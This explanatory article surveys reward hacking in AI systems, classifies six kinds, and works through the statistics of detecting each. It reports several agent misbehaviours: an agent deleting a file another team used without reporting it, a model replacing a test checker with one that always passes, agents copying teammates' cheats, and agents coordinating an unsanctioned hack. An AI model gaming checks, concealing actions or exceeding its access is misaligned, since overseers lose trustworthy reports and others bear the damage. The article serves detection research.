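# Do Different Kinds of Reward Hacking Need Different Detectors?

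## What is reward hacking, and what kinds are there?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing video game Coast Runners. The designers wanted an agent (a program that acts in an environment) to finish the race quickly, and they gave it extra points for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent instead went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the boat alongside a human example, in which some universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and rise in the ratings.

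Current AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers, hack their rewards at very different rates. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

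### Training by reward

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action the agent could take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm lets the agent act, computes a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of a policy is its expected return, roughly the average return over many runs.

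The true objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone can measure it. Because a computer has to calculate the reward, designers use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective during training or testing. They sometimes write the proxy by hand, like the points in the boat race. For language models, they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. For mathematics and code, they can use an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these proxies as lossy compression of what people want. Very different behaviours can receive the same score, so a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal marks.

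### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. In symbols, let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its value under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

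J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Their worked example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and none for the kitchen. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no change that raises its score lowers the number of clean rooms, so this proxy is unhackable. Now suppose the proxy rewards only the attic, again with 1 point. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner, while cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1. A robot that switches from the first plan to the second raises its proxy score and leaves the owner worse off.

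Even the safer proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable only if the robot cannot randomise whether it cleans a room. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, while another always cleans only the attic. The first has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, and the second has 1 for both, so the proxy ranks the second higher even though its true reward is lower. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If those frequencies can vary freely and the two sets of weights, as vectors, do not point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the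 other.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem. A single pair of wrongly ordered policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, which Skalse and colleagues concede is arguably too strict. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is looser. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

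Both definitions are of limited use for detection because they describe reward functions, not individual runs. Almost any practical proxy is hackable in the strict sense, so designers cannot rely on writing a safe one and need some way to notice hacks. But knowing that a proxy is hackable does not establish that a given system hacked it, and the theorem does not describe what a hack looks like in the record of a run.

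### Six kinds, by where the fault lies

In proxy gaming, the system exploits a flawed measure of the true objective, raising it until it no longer tracks that objective. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a detector benchmark that combines eleven public datasets, gives the example of a recommendation letter scored partly on how often it uses positive words. The model adds gratuitous superlatives instead of evidence.

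In specification gaming, a system meets the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

Reward tampering means changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. The weakness is in that process, so tampering can happen even when the measure is good. One model in Quan and colleagues' collection had to solve a number puzzle and could edit both its solution file and the test file. It replaced the checking function with one that always reports a pass.

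Reward-model overoptimisation is proxy gaming that exploits faults in a reward model trained to predict human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a language model that produces long explanations because its reward model associates verbosity with quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases. This definition excludes the early part of training, when the two often rise together.

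In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and navigated competently to the end of the level.

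Multi-agent exploitation is gaming that arises from the joint behaviour of several agents, and it may occur even if each agent behaves well alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. Outside the laboratory, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a case in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

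### Overlaps between the kinds

Many cases fit more than one of these descriptions. The circling boat in Coast Runners is proxy gaming, because the green blocks were a rough measure of progress, and also specification gaming, because the blocks were part of the task's literal terms. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, regard overoptimisation as a special case of specification gaming, and Krakovna and colleagues extend that term to tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because reward and environment together specify the task.

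Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and other reward hacking "somewhat imprecise", even though tampering looks like the most distinct kind. If the effects of tampering show up in the state of the environment, designers could in principle write a reward function that forbids all of it. An agent that tampers is then exploiting an omission in the reward function, as it would be in other kinds of reward hacking. Hacking by a group of agents can also involve the other kinds. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, the agents in that incident worked together on ways to tamper with or fool their scorer. Because the kinds overlap, a dataset's labels depend on its builders' choices as well as on the behaviour, and published taxonomies divide the kinds differently.

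The term "reward hacking" is ambiguous. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward in training from cheating on a task that a user sets in a prompt. An investigator has to know what the training rewarded to diagnose the first kind. Cheating on a user's task is visible in behaviour, and may have causes other than a faulty reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) draws a similar line between training and deployment. Quan and colleagues deliberately include both. This broad usage suits research on detectors, because whoever monitors a deployed agent often has its transcript (the record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results) but little information about its training.

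### Is goal misgeneralisation reward hacking?

Sources disagree most sharply about whether goal misgeneralisation is a kind of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues list it among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking, and university lecture slides from CS 5434 Trustworthy AI, *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025), include it as a type. Others treat the two as distinct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference using three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they write down, and the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralisation from a gap between the last two. In goal misgeneralisation, the training feedback was correct, but more than one goal fitted it. In CoinRun, for example, "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned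 the same reward until the coin moved.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) add that reward hacking is visible in the training situations, whereas a misgeneralised goal shows only after the situation changes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also treats the two as separate bodies of research.

There is a strong case for excluding misgeneralisation from reward hacking, because a system that misgeneralises may score badly when it fails. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected more and more negative reward, so it was not hacking that reward.

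In practice, it can be difficult to tell goal misgeneralisation from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed advice. If its training contained few harmful questions, the model may have misgeneralised from harmless ones. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that both failures can also occur together, and they suggest that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. If reward hacking is defined as getting a high proxy reward without achieving the true objective,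 goal misgeneralisation does not count as reward hacking. It still matters for the choice of detector, because an operator wants warning of either failure and may not know in advance which one to expect.

### Measuring a detector

A detector is any procedure that takes evidence about a system's behaviour and returns a flag or a suspicion score. It might be a program that compares test files before and after a run, or a language model that reads the transcript.

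Suppose a detector scores nine runs between 0 and 1. Four are hacks, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are honest, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the operator flags everything above 0.5, the detector catches three of the four hacks, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the five honest runs, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

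AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. The nine runs form 20 pairs of one hack and one honest run. The hack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

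The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on how common hacks are. In 1,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8%, the detector above, at its first threshold, would catch 6 of 8 hacks and raise about 198 false alarms, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%, about 86% would be correct.

This calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same from one set of runs to another, which there is good reason to doubt. A detector's performance can depend on the kind of hacking it faces, which is called modality dependence ("modality" here means the kind of hack, not text or images). Quan and colleagues tested several language models as detectors and measured their accuracy, the share of runs each classified correctly. On deception, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 92% and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 90%. On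 reward tampering, Gemini reached 99.7% and GPT-5 Nano only 58%, a difference that testing on deception alone would have missed.

A detector that works on one kind of reward hacking may not work on the others, because the kinds leave different evidence and a given detector may not be able to observe all of it. A rewritten test file appears in the record of a run, but the CoinRun agent's training record contains only correctly earned rewards.

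## What must a detector see to catch each kind?

A detector flags some observations and lets the rest pass, which makes it a statistical test. The evidence available to a test limits how well it can perform, however clever its design.

### How the evidence limits a detector

Suppose a detector can see only whether the agent changed a test file. In this invented case, agents change the file in 60% of hacking runs and in 10% of honest runs, perhaps to fix a mistake in the tests. A detector that flags every changed file has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a difference of 50 percentage points. No other rule using this signal gives a larger difference. Flagging every run raises both rates to 100%, which reduces the difference to zero.

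The general limit is the total variation distance, which Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The observations that a detector flags form one such event. Its recall is the probability of that event in a hacking run, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same event in an honest run. Let P₁ be the distribution of the evidence in hacking runs and P₀ its distribution in honest runs. Then, as Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, point out for monitors in general,

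recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀).

The best possible detector reaches this limit. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) gives the smallest achievable sum of the two error rates as 1 − TV. In the example, TV is 0.5, and the detector reaches the minimum sum of 50% by missing 40% of hacks and flagging 10% of honest runs. If hacks and honest runs are equally common, the highest possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), or 75% here.

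Processing the evidence cannot raise the limit on detection. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) uses the data processing inequality, a standard result which says that applying the same function to two distributions, even a randomised one, never increases the total variation distance between them. A summary of a transcript and a language model's verdict on it are both functions of the transcript, so the inequality applies to them. A better model may come closer to the limit, but it cannot recover a difference that the transcript does not contain.

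### When hacks leave the evidence unchanged

If the total variation distance is zero, a detector's recall equals its false-positive rate, so it does no better than flagging runs at random. The CoinRun agent's training record, for example, can look the same whether the agent learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. *SIFT* (2026), which concerns whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, proves more generally that a detector, whatever its architecture, must give two mechanisms the same score if they respond identically to every intervention it can observe. Telling such mechanisms apart takes a wider range of interventions or access to the model's internal states.

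Even a complete record of training may not be enough to catch a hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and may also accept some wrong ones, which it calls hacks. The training record includes the prompts, answers and rewards, and the model's parameters and gradients.

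They then compared a world where every accepted answer is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong but the verifier gives the same rewards. Because training responds only to the rewards, the record has the same distribution in both worlds. A monitor that uses only the record therefore raises an alarm equally often whether or not there are hacks. Even if we know that some hacks exist, the record doesn't determine which accepted answers are wrong.

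This theorem does not rule out a judge that can do the mathematics itself. Such a judge might notice the mistake in an accepted answer, but its knowledge of mathematics comes from outside the training record. Moya and colleagues propose audits, in which someone determines whether the accepted answers in a sample are correct. Each audit eliminates the possible worlds that are inconsistent with its result.

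Pooling runs can help when the difference between hacking and honest behaviour is small but not zero. Garland cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, where δ is the total variation distance for one sample. At a distance of 0.05, that means hundreds of runs. A detector could use them to establish that a system tends to hack without identifying the runs in which it did.

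### Honest behaviour also varies

The bound assumes that honest runs come from a single distribution, but an operator may see many kinds of honest run. Garland examines the same problem in detectors of AI-written student essays. Some students write in a style close to the AI's, and a detector that catches most AI essays must also flag many of those students' essays.

The same calculation applies to agents, with honest failures in place of those students. Suppose one in ten honest runs is a failure whose evidence is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the evidence from hacks. A detector with 80% recall must flag at least 75% of these failures, or 7.5% of all honest runs. The designers can reduce this figure only by accepting lower recall or collecting evidence that separates the failures from the hacks.

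Cao and colleagues tested the effect of adding evidence, though on ordinary failures rather than reward hacks. They had AI agents write programs for five tasks, along with checks meant to detect failures. They then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest and 89% in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. Changing the alarm threshold did not make the checks usable. Adding checks on 32 more statistics from a program's execution records, while keeping the program fixed, eliminated most of the misses, even when the researchers chose the statistics at random.

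Monitors that used broader evidence also raised more needless alarms. A general monitor, which learned the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary episodes, missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures. But it raised an alarm in 69% of cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. In another test, the researchers told the agents to record every kind of object and the range of every number. The resulting monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

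This is consistent with the bound, which gives the performance of the best possible detector for the evidence. That detector uses the true distributions of honest and hacking runs. A real detector has to estimate them from examples, and with few examples and many quantities to track, something will look unusual in almost every run. Extra evidence improves the best possible performance, but a detector built from too little data may fall further short of it.

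### Can one test be best for every kind?

So far we have compared honest behaviour with one kind of hack. If there are several kinds, each has its own distribution of evidence, so a test that is ideal for one may be poor for another.

Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), worked out the best test against a single alternative. It uses the likelihood ratio,

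Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x),

where p₁(x) is the probability (or probability density) of the observation x in a hacking run and p₀(x) is the same quantity in an honest run. A ratio of 10 means that the observation is ten times as common in hacking runs. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that, for a given false-positive rate, the test with the highest recall flags the observations with the highest ratios. Every observation that the detector flags uses up part of the permitted false-positive rate, and the ratio measures how much recall it gains in return. The best test therefore takes the observations with the best return first.

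Each kind of hack has its own likelihood ratio against honest behaviour. One test can be best for all kinds at every false-positive rate only if these ratios rank the possible observations in the same order. In an example from Neyman and Pearson, a measurement follows a normal distribution and every alternative raises its mean, so flagging high values is best against all of them. But if some alternatives raise the mean and others lower it, no single test is best for both. As a compromise, they suggested flagging a "good" region that includes part of the best region for each alternative.

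Two kinds of hacking can therefore share a detector without losing accuracy if they leave the same sign in different amounts, but a shared detector loses some accuracy if they leave different signs.

### A worked example with two signals

Suppose a detector receives two signals for each run. One might measure suspicious changes to files, and the other how far the score exceeds an independent estimate of what the agent achieved. In honest runs, the signals are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Kind A raises only the first signal's mean, to 2, and kind B raises only the second's, also to 2. The operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%.

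If x is the first signal and y the second, the likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2) for kind A and exp(2y − 2) for kind B. The best test for A ignores y and flags a run when x exceeds 1.645, which happens in 5% of honest runs. This test flags 64% of kind A runs but only 5% of kind B runs, because x has the same distribution in kind B runs as in honest ones.

A test that adds the signals catches 41% of each kind at a 5% false-positive rate. The sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41 in honest runs, so that rate requires a threshold of about 2.33. The test does worse on A than the specialised test because the second signal adds only noise for A.

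Flagging a run when either signal is high works better. Because this gives two chances of a false alarm, each threshold has to rise to about 1.95. The rule then catches 53% of each kind of reward hacking.

| Rule, at a 5% false-positive rate | Recall on kind A | Recall on kind B | Recall on a kind that raises both signals by 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal above 1.645 | 64% | 5% | 41% |
| Sum above 2.33 | 41% | 41% | 64% |
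| Either signal above 1.95 | 53% | 53% | 50% |

The last column shows that the either-signal rule is not always the better compromise, since adding the signals works best when a hack affects both moderately. *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2023) describes the general pattern. Tests that add up squared signals do well when an effect is spread over many measurements, and tests that use the largest signal do well when the effect is strong in only a few. However, *Consistency of p-norm based tests in high dimensions* (2021) proves that another test in the same family can detect some effects that these two sorts of test together fail to detect reliably.

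If A and B are equally common, a cleverer rule could not recover the 64%. By the lemma, the rule with the highest average recall averages the two likelihood ratios and flags the runs with the highest results. It also catches about 53% of each kind, so the either-signal rule is already close to the best available. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, where they looked for an unknown group of colluding agents. They considered using either the largest likelihood ratio over all possible groups or the average of the ratios. Theory did not favour either, and none of the methods they tested was best on every task.

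A general detector catches almost as many hacks as a specialised one when every kind leaves strong evidence, but it falls further behind when the evidence is weak and there are many kinds to look for. The loss from 64% to 53% is for two kinds that each raise their own signal by 2. If each raised its signal by 4, the specialised test would catch 99% of its own kind and the either-signal rule 98% of both. If there were six kinds, each raising a different signal by 2, an either-signal rule covering all six would catch only about 38% of each.

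### What "different detectors" can mean

People who say that different kinds of hacking need different detectors may have in mind different evidence, different decision rules or different trained models.

Differences in evidence matter most, because no later step can make up for missing evidence. In the two-signal example, a detector that receives only the second signal can catch at most 5% of kind A at a 5% false-positive rate. With the first signal, the limit on recall minus false-positive rate rises from zero to 68 points. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an experiment with two detection channels that receive different evidence and sometimes disagree. In one, GPT-4o reads the problem and the agent's final code but not the agent's tool-call history, so it has no direct evidence of what the agent did to other files.

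Two detectors may also apply different decision rules to the same evidence. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the records of agents that could inflate a completion score. With one prompt, the model caught 13 of 14 attempts to manipulate the score but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, the same model flagged none of the honest failures but caught only 4 of the attempts. The records were the same, but the prompt changed how readily the model flagged them.

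Models can differ in how well they detect reward hacking from the same evidence. When Kezendirane gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama the same inputs and prompt, Gemini separated manipulation from honest failures with inflated scores with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for Llama. The Gemini estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.93, because there were only 14 manipulation attempts. Still, one model's poor performance is weak evidence that the inputs lack the necessary information, since a better model may be able to find it.

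These distinctions matter because, in a trivial sense, one detector is always enough. An operator can combine six specialised detectors into a single detector that flags a run whenever any of the six does.

Combining detectors in this way raises the false-positive rate. In the two-signal example, joining two specialised tests with "or" at 5% each gives a rate of almost 10%. Six independent tests would give about 26%. To bring the total back to 5%, the operator has to raise the thresholds and lose recall, as the either-signal rule does. The loss is smaller if the detectors' false positives occur on the same runs. Kezendirane combined Gemini with a simple two-rule check and found one false alarm among the 35 honest failures, the same number as each produced alone.

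Running several detectors also takes computing time. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a system with a specialised algorithm for each of six categories of hacking. The system reduced its average overhead from 8.3% to 4.2% by skipping the computationally heavy algorithms when its confidence about a run was already high. Audits may also require expert labour, and some tests require a new environment. It is therefore useful to ask what evidence each kind of hacking requires and whether an operator has the resources to collect it all.

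### The least evidence for each kind

For proxy gaming, a detector needs a second measure of success, because the proxy would rise in the same way if the system were really improving. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for a proxy that rises while independently assessed performance falls. Detecting reward-model overoptimisation also requires a second measure. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves that any distribution of rewards could arise either because every reward is deserved or because every reward is inflated by the same amount, and a detector that sees only the rewards cannot tell which. Scoring each answer again in a standard form can help, but only if the exploit affects the two scores differently.

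A detector needs more than a second measure to catch specification gaming. Kezendirane constructed three runs that each had a proxy score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5. In one, the agent processed every order but made honest mistakes. In another, it marked unfinished orders as complete, and in the last it removed unfinished orders from the list. Kezendirane told the runs apart by undoing the suspect actions and recalculating the score. The honest run still scored 1.0, while the other two fell to 0.5. This method requires a record of the agent's actions and an understanding of which ones defeat the purpose of the task.

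To detect reward tampering, an operator needs a record that the agent cannot alter. Kezendirane mentions an earlier benchmark, RewardHackingAgents, that compares the reported result with a trusted reference and logs file access and changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A trusted copy of the reward code cannot reveal that an agent is feeding false information to an intact function, so a detector also needs a trustworthy source of information about what the function was supposed to measure.

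To catch goal misgeneralisation, a detector must see how the model behaves when its situation changes, or see inside the model. Catching multi-agent exploitation may require looking at the agents' records together, since each record can look harmless alone.

The table lists the minimum evidence a detector generally needs to catch each kind. Individual cases can require less, such as when an agent writes in its transcript that it plans to cheat. A detector that has this evidence can still fail by misinterpreting it.

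| Kind | Evidence that can look the same in honest runs | Least evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | The proxy reward | The proxy reward and an independent measure of the true objective |
| Specification gaming | The proxy reward and the score-outcome gap | The agent's actions, the purpose of the task, and the score without the suspect actions |
| Reward tampering | The reported reward | A protected record of the reward process and its inputs, or a trusted recalculation |
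| Reward-model overoptimisation | Scores from one reward model | A second judgement of the same answers that does not share the reward model's faults |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Rewards and behaviour in training situations | Behaviour where the intended and learned goals call for different actions, or internal states that distinguish the goals |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Each agent's record on its own | Linked records from the agents involved, including their effects on one another |

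## Do proxy gaming and reward-model overoptimisation show up in the scores?

To detect proxy gaming, an operator has to compare the proxy reward with something else. The most direct comparison is the score-outcome gap, the proxy reward minus an independent measure of what the system achieved. An operator can also measure how far the policy has drifted from a trusted policy, or how much the scores for its answers vary across several reward models.

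### What a gap means

The proxy and the independent measure must be on a common scale to be compared. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change how it ranks answers, so only the gains since the start of training are comparable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

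Optimising a noisy proxy can open a gap between proxy score and true quality even when it still improves true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality, because high scores come partly from positive errors. The gap is 1 point, but a higher score still predicts a better answer.

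True reward starts to fall once the gap between proxy and true reward grows faster than the proxy reward. Monitoring how this gap changes during training is therefore more useful than raising an alarm at any gap, especially since honest mistakes can also cause one.

### Where true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues measured this decline in 2022 using GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimised against these proxies in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

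They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance. To estimate it, one samples answers from the new policy, takes the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the new policy than under the old one, and averages the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

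R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. With both methods, larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, true reward on the best-of-n curve peaks where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) = 2. True reward there is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The KL divergence for best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a distance of 2 (a divergence of 4) corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. The table assumes that the proxy score equals d, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d.

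| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Proxy reward | True reward | Score-outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| About 147 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The proxy column rises steadily, so it doesn't show where true reward peaks. The gap between proxy and true reward is already 0.25 at d = 1, when further optimisation would still increase true reward. Between d = 2 and d = 3, the gap grows by 1.25 while the proxy grows by 1, so true reward falls. On the reinforcement-learning curve, true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

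*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined how the peak true reward depends on the number of preference comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. As M increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak grew roughly as √(log M). If it followed that formula exactly, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak by only about 40%. The paper also derives that the optimal KL divergence grows in proportion to log M. Optimising beyond that risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

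### Drift from the starting policy

Within one optimisation method, a policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is a fairly good guide to where true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. If the peak always came at the same distance, an operator could stop training there without measuring true reward.

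The peak moves, however, when the reward model or the training method changes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods, because a policy can move a long way without changing either the proxy or the true reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

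Limiting drift during training doesn't solve the problem either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model close to its reference policy in an initial round of training can increase later reward hacking when the model's answers move outside the data on which the reward model was trained.

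### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether drift could serve as a detector in four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID-19 response, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. The paper used nine faulty proxy rewards. Some gave the wrong weights to the right goals, some substituted a different measure of the same concept, and one measured only part of the road network.

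Making the policies more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks, lowered true reward for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving quickly but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

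An operator who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Hacking occurred in most cases despite a significant positive correlation between proxy and true reward, so even a strong correlation was not reassuring.

Pan and colleagues gave each detector a trusted policy that people had verified as acceptable, so it could look for such changes without measuring true reward. At regular points in a run, the detector compared the trusted and unknown policies' probability distributions over actions, using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance. The suspicion score was either the average distance over the run or the difference between the largest and smallest distances. The table gives the AUROC for telling problematic policies from acceptable ones.

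| Environment and fault in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging, wrong weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Traffic merging, only part of the road measured | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Traffic merging, speed instead of commute time | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

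No detector was best on every task, and each had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one. The averages did better on three tasks and the range did better on two. Choosing between them resembles choosing between adding signals and taking the largest. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger policy differed from the smaller one mainly by imposing restrictions earlier, which may be why the range worked well there. The figures for that task are rough because it had only 13 policies, which form 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy.

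The 0.45 means that acceptable policies on that task were slightly more likely than problematic ones to be far from the trusted policy. This reflects a deeper weakness of drift, which measures how far a policy is from the trusted one but not whether it is better or worse. A policy that has improved on the trusted one can therefore look as suspicious as one that games the proxy.

### Disagreement among reward models

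Reward models that make different mistakes should disagree about an answer that exploits only one model's mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each by varying the seed again during fine-tuning. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary preference data. But when the researchers optimised a policy against one of them, the reward models increasingly disagreed about the policy's answers, especially reward models from different pretraining runs.

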